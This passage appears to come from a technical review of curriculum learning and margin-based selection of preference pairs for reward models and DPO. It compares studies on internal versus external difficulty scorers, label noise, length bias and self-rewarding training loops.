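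Lin and colleagues may also have first trained the reward model briefly on some of the pairs, as Kumar and colleagues did with all their examples in self-paced learning. The model's initial ratings would then be better, but it would have trained on some of the pairs it was about to rate, so the first stage would have the direct contamination that the later stages avoid. Reporting the first-stage ratings would show which of these happened.

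### Whether the internal scorer is more accurate

Lin and colleagues claim that the internal scorer judges difficulty more accurately. Their evidence is that its stages cover a narrower range of external reward distances than the prompt-built stages do. This can't show that the internal scorer is more accurate than the external one, because they used the external scorer to measure those distances. If they had added stages sorted by the external scorer, those stages would have had the narrowest possible ranges.

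Suppose the two scorers' distances are normally distributed, and one scorer is used to divide the data into four equal stages. If the scorers are uncorrelated, the other scorer's distances vary as much within a stage as across the whole dataset. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical standard deviation within a stage is 89% of the whole dataset's. It is 67% with a correlation of 0.8 and 37% with perfect agreement. Narrow stages are therefore a sign that the two models agree, but they don't show which model is closer to human judgement.

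Narrower stages don't seem to produce better models either. On the same mixed data, the wider prompt-built stages did about as well as the internal scorer's. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that some variety in difficulty within each stage may help a model generalise. If so, a scorer that sorted the pairs perfectly could still be a poor choice for building a curriculum.

Lin and colleagues didn't test the internal scorer against human preferences, but they report how often finished reward models from ordinary RLAIF agree with human labels. The figures for Gemma and LLaMA are 59% and 71% on harmlessness, 69% and 76% on helpfulness, and 71% and 82% on summarisation. An internal scorer partway through training is unlikely to be much more accurate than these models. Its order was still useful, which suggests that a curriculum doesn't need a scorer that predicts human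 choices especially well.

### Other differences between the two scorers

The comparison changes much more than whether the scorer is internal or external. TextEval has 70 billion parameters, while the internal scorers start from models with about 2, 8 or 32 billion. TextEval judges by writing text, and the internal scorers produce a number directly. TextEval's training data is undisclosed, and it shares a model family with the labeller and one of the learners.

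The scorers may also have applied different standards. The internal scorer learns from labels for one task at a time, so in the harmlessness experiment it learns what the labeller considers harmless. TextEval was not trained for this experiment, and Lin and colleagues don't say whether they told it which task it was judging. Suppose two replies to an insult are equally polite, but only one gives good advice. A general-purpose scorer may give them very different scores, even though the pair is difficult to rank on harmlessness alone. This could help explain why the external order made results worse in the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks.

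A general lack of ability is a less likely explanation. TextEval scored 93.2% on the safety part of RewardBench and 90.1% on the difficult chat pairs in NVIDIA's comparison of reward models. Those scores make it hard to dismiss TextEval as a weak judge, though they don't show that it can rank two similar answers from the same model by difficulty.

The internal scorer also has the advantage that its ratings can change when a pair has become easier since the previous stage, while the external scorer's ratings stay fixed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use updated ratings for a similar reason in *AdaCuRL*, where they train models to solve mathematical problems. They argue that ratings from people or expert models don't capture what is difficult for the model being trained. In their method, the model attempts each problem 100 times, and the share of wrong answers is the difficulty, so a problem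 with 30 correct answers has a difficulty of 0.70. In an extended version, the model rates the problems again after a first round of training.

Li and colleagues check every attempt against a known answer, so a problem that the model consistently gets wrong is rated as difficult. But if a reward model scores the worse response in a preference pair much higher than the better one, the pair has a large reward distance and counts as easy. Evidence that self-rating works for mathematics therefore wouldn't automatically apply to preferences.

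The internal and external scorers also differ in how much compute they need. Lin and colleagues assume that compute is proportional to the number of pairs scored times the number of parameters. On that assumption, scoring with the internal model takes the equivalent of 4.5, 18 and 72 billion parameters per pair in the dataset for the three base models, while the external scorer takes 70 billion in every case. Self-scoring therefore needs much less compute for the two smaller models and about the same for the largest. Pang and colleagues use ratings already in the dataset, so they need no compute for scoring.

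Lin and colleagues warn that finer stages would bring "exponentially increasing computational costs", but their own accounting implies a slower increase. With K equal stages, the number of scored pairs is

N (K − 1)(K + 2) / 2K

This gives 2.25 N for 4 stages, 4.4 N for 8 and 8.4 N for 16, so doubling the number of stages roughly doubles the compute. Testing whether more frequent updates help would be feasible.

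A better test of why the internal scorer outperformed the external one would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train a copy of the reward model for the same task on separate pairs, use it to score all the training pairs once, and keep those scores fixed. If this copy did as well as the internal scorer, updating the scores would not be important, and the external scorer's disadvantage would more likely come from its size, type or training. Hacohen and Weinshall's work on images gives some reason to expect this result, because fixed rankings from a fully trained copy of the learner worked well there. Researchers could also train the external scorer briefly on the task's own labels, using separate pairs, to see whether its disadvantage disappears once both scorers use the same standard.

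## Training experiments that keep or drop pairs by margin

The curricula in Lin and colleagues' experiment eventually used every pair. Many researchers instead keep some pairs and discard the rest, so a mistaken rating can remove a pair permanently. They disagree about whether to keep the pairs with the largest margins or the smallest.

### Keeping the pairs that held-out models find easy

Gao and colleagues make the most careful case for keeping easy pairs. They use DPO to train six held-out scorers, two for each of three random splits of the data. This takes as much compute as three full training runs, all before the main run starts.

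They define difficulty in two ways. The learned step of a pair is the earliest training step after which its implicit signed margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. They compute it only for pairs outside the training data, so it doesn't depend on when the model saw the pair. Computing it requires scoring every pair again after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. The second measure takes less compute. It is the validation loss, −log σ(m), averaged over the three models that did not train on the pair, where m is the implicit signed margin. Because the loss uses the sign, the pairs that these models rank opposite to the label count as the most difficult.

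To see whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair, Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters each trained on ten different subsets. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Within each model, the average step at which it learned a pair correlated with the pair's average validation loss at 0.92 to 0.93, so validation loss, which takes less compute, is a justified substitute. But some of the late pairs could be mislabelled rather than hard. Models would also learn a wrongly labelled pair late in every run, because it contradicts what they learn from the rest of the data.

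Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs, in order from easy to difficult. Using half of UltraFeedback, it achieved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 28.9% with Mistral-7B and 25.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 12.5% and 15.5% for ordinary DPO on all the data. Gao and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 9–16%, meaning percentage points. Correcting for answer length reduces the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and they acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They took the figures for ordinary DPO from another paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gap. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, since the easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled.

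GPT-4-Turbo judged those results, but most of the analysis behind the method was graded by ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled much of the Skywork data. Its grades support the findings described earlier that flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs doesn't help, and that the best share of the data to train on rises with model size, from 64% for the smallest model to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the largest. ArmoRM didn't choose the training pairs, so it wasn't grading the results of its own selection. But each share is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs, and a bias toward long answers in ArmoRM's scores could shift the peaks.

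Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that 3-billion-parameter models had ordered by difficulty. It did slightly worse than when models of its own size ordered the pairs. Rating difficulty for the specific model being trained seems to help a little, but most of the ranking carries over from one model to another.

### What the hardest pairs look like

Examples from the paper help explain why flipping failed. Around the 60th percentile of validation loss, the labels are correct but the tasks need skills that a small model lacks, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the highest losses, some labels are wrong. One prompt asks only for punctuation, but the preferred answer adds a long passage about the scenery of the Inside Passage, while the rejected answer just punctuates the text. Flipping the 40% of pairs with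 the highest loss corrects labels like this one but also reverses correct labels, such as those on the arithmetic tasks.

The three easiest pairs all have a rejected answer in the same babyish style, full of giggling and bouncing. In one of the three hardest, the preferred answer begins "Oh my gosh!" and gushes about the World Cup, while the rejected answer is a plain "Yes." The held-out models had apparently learned from other pairs that this style loses, so they gave a high loss to a pair in which it wins. In this case the plain "Yes" probably was the better answer. But if long answers usually win in a dataset, pairs in which a short answer was rightly preferred also get a high loss, and Selective DPO drops them.

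An external scorer would have chosen different pairs. Gao and colleagues compared validation loss with the margins between ArmoRM's scores and between GPT-4's ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have lower margins, but the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped so much that neither margin predicted the loss well.

### The argument for small gaps

Qi and colleagues instead keep the pairs with the smallest margins. They note that the model is most uncertain at a margin of zero, and that the gradient weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.05 at 3.

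Both arguments favor pairs with margins near zero only if no margin is negative, which Qi and colleagues assume for well-aligned data. As margins fall below zero, the gradient weight keeps rising but the uncertainty drops. At a margin of −3, the gradient weight is 0.95, while the uncertainty is as low as at 3. A footnote in the paper confirms that the method ranks pairs by signed margin, so the most negative pairs come first. Suppose the margins in a dataset are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% are then negative, and the lowest tenth all lie below −1.56. A method meant to find borderline cases would mostly select pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the scorer's ranking.

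In the main experiments, a Llama-3 model scores the pairs, and Qi and colleagues train other models on the pairs it selects. The table shows, in percent, RewardBench accuracy for reward models trained on the selected data and length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for language models trained with DPO.

| Dataset | RewardBench: lowest tenth | Random tenth | All data | AlpacaEval 2: lowest tenth | Random tenth | All data |
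|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the lowest-margin tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth in all eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2 the leads are only 0.9 to 1.3 points, about one standard error or less. The paper states that its reward models beat those trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in its table they do so in 11 of 20 (55%). The full dataset also had the higher overall score on three of the four datasets.

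The largest lead over random selection was on the Skywork data. It comes mostly from RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, where accuracy was 78%, against 64% for random selection. About a tenth of the Skywork pairs come from OffsetBias, whose losing answers look good but contain errors. A scorer that overrates polished answers would give those pairs negative margins, so the lowest tenth may contain many of them. They are also good training data for judging difficult chat pairs. If this explains the result, low margins were useful because someone had deliberately added correctly labelled pairs with misleading losing answers.

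On SHP, where the labels come from people's choices, the very lowest margins look much less useful. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins gave a RewardBench accuracy of 62.8%, against 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. Wrong labels among the pairs with the most negative margins would explain this better than a shortage of data, which is unlikely to be the reason because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%.

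### The argument from label noise

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping pairs with large preference differences. Most preference datasets record a single vote per pair. If 60% of people would prefer an answer, one vote still records it as either the winner or the loser. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take more than 90 votes. When nearly everyone agrees on a pair, one vote is already close to the true share.

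One paper trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score the same data, and kept the pairs with a large reward distance. The distances were informative even though the model had been trained on the pairs it scored. GPT-4 compared the answers in 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest distances, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The paper reports better reward models and better final language models from the filtered data, with GPT-4 again as the judge.

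The paper's derivation is weaker than its experiment. It measures the squared difference between the loss computed from one vote and the loss that the true preference would give, and concludes that larger margins reduce it. For a single pair with margin m and true probability σ(m), that difference is

m · σ(−m)

The product of the two factors is zero at a margin of 0, rises to 0.28 at a margin of about 1.3, and then falls. The paper reaches its conclusion by averaging the two factors separately, as if they were independent.

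The case against small gaps is clearer in the gradient. In the linear model, the push along the feature difference d is σ(−m) if the label favours the first answer and −σ(m) if it favours the second. If people prefer the first answer with probability p, the push has

average p − σ(m), standard deviation √(p(1 − p))

Suppose a learner has a margin of 0 on two pairs. If experts choose the better answer 95% of the time for the pair about the slow database query, the average push is 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If 55% prefer the first answer for the pair about red wine on a carpet, the average push is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and it would take about a hundred such labels for the standard error to fall to the size of the average push. The gradient from a single label is equally large in both cases, so its size alone is a poor guide.

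The two sides are therefore talking about different margins, since the gradient argument is that the learner's current margin should be small, and the label-noise argument is that the true margin should be large.

Yang and colleagues avoided most of the noise by collecting labels after selecting the pairs. Their learner generated eight answers to each prompt and computed the implicit reward distances itself, and a reward model called PairRM then labelled the chosen pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest distances gave the best models, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest distances. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest distances to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate. But PairRM was also one of the two graders, so when PairRM graded the results, every label counted as correct, however close the pair. Human annotators would have disagreed on many of the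 close pairs.

### Subtracting one margin from the other

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* turns this distinction into a formula. Its alignment potential is

|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

where the explicit margin comes from an external reward model and the implicit one from the learner before training. The reasoning is that a perfectly trained learner would have an implicit margin equal to the explicit one, so the difference estimates how much the learner still has to gain. The idea resembles the method described earlier that subtracts a held-out model's loss from the learner's loss.

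The margins in the first three rows of the table are made up for illustration. The last row is an example from the paper, in which the reward model scored the wrong answer higher.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Rule: keep large explicit | Rule: keep small implicit | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, Paris or Lyon | 5.0 | 4.5 | Keep | Drop | 0.5 |
| Red wine on a carpet | 0.3 | 0.2 | Drop | Keep | 0.1 |
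| Slow database query | 5.0 | 0.2 | Keep | Keep | 4.8 |
| Mislabelled pair | 6.2 | −5.5 | Keep | Drop | 0.7 |

The two older rules conflict on the first two pairs. Alignment potential ranks the database query first and both of those pairs low, because the learner already knows about Paris and there is little to learn about the carpet.

The absolute values greatly lower the score of the mislabelled pair in the last row. Without them, it would get 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average on that version of the measure. With them, it gets 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels considerably more often among the top tenth of pairs when the formula used absolute values. But the pair would also have received 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the learner confidently wrong, so protecting against errors in the external scorer also means missing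 the learner's most confident mistakes.

Alignment potential still depends heavily on the reward model, because the explicit margin serves as the target and any bias in it is counted as part of what the learner has to gain. The two margins must also be on comparable scales, which requires tuning the constant β. Doubling β doubles the implicit margins, which changes the alignment potential of the Paris pair to −4.0 and that of the carpet pair to −0.1, reversing their order. Choosing β also means taking a position in the dispute over which pairs to keep, since a very small β ranks pairs by explicit margin alone and a very large one favors pairs with small implicit margins.

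At the start of training, the learner is identical to its reference model, so every DPO implicit reward is zero. The paper instead uses β times the average log-probability per token, which reflects how natural an answer is to the model rather than what the model has learned from preferences.

The experiments used two versions of UltraFeedback and kept the top 40% of each. The models being trained wrote the answers, and ArmoRM supplied the labels and the explicit margins. Compared with a random 40%, selecting by alignment potential raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting large explicit margins and selecting small implicit ones each also beat random selection. Because the data, labels and benchmarks were the same, this is good evidence that both rules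 can work. The paper also proves that always choosing the pair with the largest remaining gap needs less than half as many steps as random choice. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and uses the gap without the absolute values on each margin, so it doesn't cover the practical formula.

### Using small-margin pairs in a different way

Pang and colleagues question whether researchers have to select pairs by margin. They argue that small-margin pairs do harm mainly because the DPO loss rewards only the difference between the two answers. Training can raise that difference while making both answers less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. For example, if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the implicit margin still rises by 0.16 at β = 0.1.

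MixDPO first applies DPO to the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gap. It then applies supervised fine-tuning to the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and ignoring the other. This also reduces the harm from a wrong label. When both answers are good, imitating the worse one does little damage, whereas DPO would teach the model to avoid the better one.

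With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama-3-8B trained with MixDPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO (20.4%) and Selective DPO (20.5%). For Mistral-7B, MixDPO led on AlpacaEval 2 (7.7%, compared with 5.1% for DPO). It also beat DPO on one of the two Arena-Hard scores and was about level on the other. The most direct evidence for fine-tuning on small-margin pairs comes from three runs of Llama-3-8B with the same first stage. Fine-tuning on these pairs at the end gave a higher length-corrected win rate than dropping them or continuing with DPO.

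However, the gain is fragile. Raising the threshold to 1 reduced the length-corrected win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 left the rate at 3.8%, about where the model started. Swapping the last tenth of the data with the tenth just before it reduced the rate to 8.7%. If small-margin pairs in general suit fine-tuning, the neighbouring tenth should have worked nearly as well.

Replacing the dataset's ratings with margins from the Skywork reward model gave 7.1%, below ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues blame the reward model, but that run also used a tenth of the main run's learning rate, so it is weak evidence about which scorer is better.

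### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Scorer | Uses the label's sign? | Pairs kept for preference training | Source of labels | Grader or benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out copies of the learner | Yes | Highest margins, about half | Existing datasets | GPT-4-Turbo, ArmoRM |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Reward model trained on the same pairs | No | Largest distances | People | GPT-4 |
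| Qi and colleagues | A different model with preference training | Yes | Lowest margins, a tenth | Existing datasets | RewardBench, GPT-4o |
| Yang and colleagues | The learner, on new answers | No, labels come later | Smallest distances | PairRM | PairRM, GPT-4 |
| *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins* | ArmoRM and the learner | No | Highest alignment potential, 40% | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
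| Pang and colleagues | Ratings in the dataset | Yes, but never negative | Gaps of at least 0.5 | The same ratings | GPT-4.1 |

The sign of the margin probably matters most. A "small margin" is close to zero for Yang and colleagues but often strongly negative for Qi and colleagues, while Selective DPO drops the negative pairs first. Yang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't support keeping negative pairs. It doesn't contradict Selective DPO either, because their pairs had no labels that could be wrong when they were selected. A useful experiment would divide Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth into pairs with margins near zero and pairs with margins far below zero, and train on each group separately.

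The effect of selecting by margin also depends on the scorer. Deng and colleagues kept the tenth of UltraFeedback with the largest implicit margins and beat random selection by 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 for both Llama models. Qi and colleagues gained 0.9 points by keeping the pairs with the lowest margins. Deng and colleagues' scorer had trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a large margin meant that a pair fitted the dataset's main pattern. Qi and colleagues' scorer had learned its preferences from other data, so its low margins may partly reflect a difference between its standards and UltraFeedback's. Among studies that use UltraFeedback with fixed labels, those that keep high-margin pairs report larger effects.

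Standards can differ greatly in safety data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular datasets. It classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because the label only marks the safer of two answers. It classified 87.2% of the rejected answers in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF as safe, because the label often reflects helpfulness. A scorer trained to score safe answers higher could give many HH-RLHF pairs negative margins even though the annotators followed their instructions.

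In Qi and colleagues' comparison, Selective DPO did no better than random selection on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. But they kept only the easiest tenth of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept half and warned that training on too few easy pairs also hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues used validation loss.

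The way answers are graded can change which training method wins. Gao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with Selective DPO. It beat ordinary DPO on raw win rate in both studies, by 25.3% to 15.5% in one and 30.4% to 16.8% in the other. When win rates are corrected for answer length, Selective DPO leads by 6.7 points in the first study but trails by 0.5 in the second. The studies used different versions of GPT-4 as judges, and their training runs may also have differed. At least part of the advantage of easy pairs seems to depend on how a benchmark treats long answers.

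Chat benchmarks also fail to show that both kinds of selection can reduce accuracy on mathematics and reasoning. All four models that Gao and colleagues tested scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B's score fell from 30.4% to 14.5%, partly because the model gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of half brought the score back to 28.6%. Qi and colleagues kept the opposite end of the ranking, and for every dataset their reward models were less accurate on the reasoning part of RewardBench than models trained on all the data. On the Skywork data, their model's accuracy was 61%, compared with 84% for the model trained on the full dataset.

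## Repeated rounds in which a model scores and selects its own training data

In Lin and colleagues' four-stage curriculum, the internal scorer set only the order of the pairs, because another model had already labelled them. Many self-training methods give more control to the model, which scores a pool of answers, treats the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one, trains on the pairs with the largest margins, and then scores the next pool with its updated parameters.

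An error in one round can therefore become a training label in the next. The loop also means that negative margins can no longer warn of wrong labels, because a model that labels its own pairs marks the response it scores higher as preferred, so the margin is never negative.

### How a small preference for length can grow

Suppose a reward model scores answers with the formula

score = a × quality + b × length

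where length is in hundreds of words. At the start a is 1 and b is 0.25, so 400 extra words count as much as one unit of quality. The quality differences between paired answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The length differences have a standard deviation of 200 words and are unrelated to quality. In each round, the model labels a new pool of such pairs and trains on the quarter with the largest margins. Training adds to each weight 0.2 times the average difference between the winning and losing answers.

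| Rounds completed | Average reward distance | Model prefers the longer answer | Model prefers the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 65% | 85% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 72% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 79% | 71% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 83% | 67% |

The winners selected in the first round are on average 1.47 units better and 147 words longer. The weights on quality and length both rise by 0.29, which increases the weight on quality by 29% but more than doubles the weight on length. After three rounds, the model chooses the worse answer more than twice as often as before. Its average reward distance has also tripled, so anyone judging by its margins would wrongly conclude that it has become much better at telling answers apart.

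The bias grows here because length varies more than quality. If the length differences had a standard deviation of 100 words, both weights would grow in proportion and accuracy would stay the same. With a smaller standard deviation, the loop would gradually correct the bias. The average reward distance rises in all three cases, so it can't show which one is happening. (Weighting the pairs by the Bradley–Terry loss would make the steps smaller but wouldn't change which weight grows faster.)

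Length bias also appears in actual self-training loops. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO-trained model's implicit reward was used to label new pairs of answers, and the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. After a length penalty was subtracted from the reward, the winning answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

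Length bias may not show up in a check on the original preference data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that implicit rewards had little or no correlation with length on answers like those in the training data. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward. Adding a length penalty to DPO only partly solves the problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length still explained 19–37% of the variance in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty.

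An external scorer doesn't necessarily prevent the growth either. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a separate reward model to label new answers in each round. Without a length penalty, the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round.

### A reward model that labels its own pairs

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest successes in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*. They trained a seed reward model on 15% of the available labels and used it to label the remaining pairs. The model scores each answer from 0 to 1. In the first two rounds, they kept pairs in which one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. In the third, they kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.3, even if the model rated both answers good or both bad. Each round also reused training data from earlier rounds.

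The table shows accuracy on held-out labels in percent, averaged over three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Seed model | After self-training | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Reddit summaries | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 67.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |

All 12 combinations of model and dataset improved, by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Because the reward model did not produce the held-out labels, this is good evidence that the loop was not just confirming its own errors. The models trained on UltraFeedback also improved on RewardBench, by at least 7 points each. (The overall scores in the paper don't match the averages of the four category scores, but the gain is at least that large on both.)

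Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from the self-assigned labels. An accuracy of 57.5% is low for a reward model trained on thousands of pairs, so the seed models' training may have ended too early. Training them for longer on the same 15% of labels would test this. Labelled data probably also helped in choosing the score thresholds, which Huang and colleagues did by comparing how well the resulting reward models performed.

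The second round added the least, and it lowered accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute this to too many similar, easy pairs, so they changed the filter for the third round. They also report that the score gaps between similar answers widened in the third round, which they interpret as better discrimination. In the invented example the gaps also widened while accuracy fell, so the support for their interpretation comes from the held-out labels.

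Their convergence proof is less persuasive. It assumes that the seed model is right more than half the time, both overall and when it is confident, and concludes that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The invented example satisfies both assumptions when they are applied to pairs, but its accuracy falls in every round. The proof assumes that training on mostly correct labels is enough to improve the model, but those labels can still contain a consistent bias.

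In this experiment, the reward models labelled only answers from fixed datasets. The researchers then used the reward models to train language models, which GPT-4 generally preferred to versions without reinforcement learning. But these language models never wrote answers for another round of labelling, so the experiment does not show whether their answers would have grown longer with each round.

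### A language model that selects by its own margins

In *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025), a language model selects its own training data. It first trains with DPO on all the original pairs. In each of two further rounds, it rates the original pairs by its own signed implicit margin and keeps the 70% with the highest values. It also writes several answers to each prompt and pairs the two with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The new pairs with the largest margins make up the remaining 30% of the data.

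The scorer has therefore already trained on every original pair it rates, but its ratings were still useful. When Ko and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, their method beat ordinary DPO by more than it did on the original labels. Evidently, the scorer's ratings still differed between correct and reversed labels, even after it had trained on both.

With Claude 3 as the judge, the method beat a multi-round version of DPO in most comparisons on the two smaller models. On AlpacaEval prompts, its win rate against the starting model was 74.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, compared with 64.5% for DPO, and 70.7% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 63.2%. For Mistral-7B, its win rate was slightly lower than DPO's, at 86.9% compared with 89.0%.

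The self-scored method also outperformed feedback from an external reward model, 66.1% to 64.6% on HH-RLHF and 62.7% to 59.5% on Reddit summaries. Claude 3 is outside the training loop, so these results are evidence that self-selection helped, although Claude could share some of the model's preferences.

Ko and colleagues include a safeguard because they recognise that self-scoring can introduce bias. From the third round, the implicit reward is a weighted average:

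reward = 0.7 × change in log-probability over the last round + 0.3 × change over the round before

This averaging would not remove a preference for long answers that persists through both rounds. In the ablation, moderate weights on the older round gave better win rates than large ones, but all the results were within about 2.5 points of each other. With the chosen weight, the selected pairs were also nearly the same as those selected without averaging, with a similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two rounds are too few to show whether the averaging prevents slow drift.

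Another ablation varied the amount of self-generated data. With the total fixed, a mixture of original and generated pairs worked better than either kind alone. Adding generated pairs to the original ones helped until there were twice as many generated pairs as original ones. At three times as many, the win rate fell slightly, and Ko and colleagues suggest model bias or repetitive answers as the cause.

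They also found that, of four ways to select data, selection by implicit margin produced the model whose implicit rewards depended least on answer length. But they measured this on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, and *Disentangling Length from Quality* found length bias mainly on answers that models wrote themselves.

### Rounds that made models worse

In a self-rewarding language model, the same model writes the answers and judges them. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested two such models over successive rounds. Each model wrote five answers to a prompt, ranked them by implicit reward and trained on the best and worst as a pair. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions with known answers.

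| Scorer | Llama-3: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-2: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| The model itself, with a consistency check | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| External reward model and correct answers | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Plain self-rewarding hardly helped the stronger model and lowered the weaker one's score by 9 points. The external scorer did much better with Llama-2, but it also used the correct answers to the training questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an independent reward model.

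The consistency check compares the model's ranking of the five answers with the ranking by the model from the round before. The consistency rate C is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are opposite and 0.5 on average if they are unrelated. In plain self-rewarding, C was only 0.39 and then 0.46, so successive models ranked answers no more alike than chance. The check mixes the loss for the chosen label with the loss for the reversed label:

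C × loss(chosen label) + (1 − C) × loss(reversed label)

This loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen label a probability of C, which corresponds to a margin of log[C / (1 − C)]. For C = 0.73, that margin is about 1, and training reduces any larger margin, which it would not do with an ordinary label. Wang, He and colleagues average C over all prompts, so the check makes the model less confident about every pair, not just the doubtful ones.

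Other methods use consistency to decide which labels to trust. *ConsistRM* (2026) stores a reward model's earlier labels for each example and withholds a preference when the model's current judgement conflicts with them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's written judgements with its implicit rewards and trains on pairs where the two agree. These checks can catch unstable labels, but they would miss a consistent bias, such as always favouring the longer answer.

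Self-scoring failures are easier to see in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, because researchers can compare every self-assigned reward with the correct answer. Some methods have a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that give the most common answer. If 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and 4 give the right one, such a method rewards the 10 wrong attempts but not the 4 right ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The more confident the model is in its mistake, the more of its wrong attempts receive a reward.

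Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tracked these errors during training. The share of rewards that were wrong grew, and most of the errors came to be rewards for wrong answers. In a controlled experiment that held the total error constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different sources of reward and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy and how often at least one of eight attempts was correct, both in percent.

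| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's own judgements | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Two models pooled | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Self-judgement left the model far worse than it started. Majority voting raised average accuracy but reduced the chance of finding a correct answer in eight attempts, probably because the model's answers became less varied. As a remedy, Tan and colleagues train two models on different problems, pool their answers and give less weight to a majority answer when the models disagree. This came within 1.4 points of training on correct answers, although the two models could still make the same mistake.

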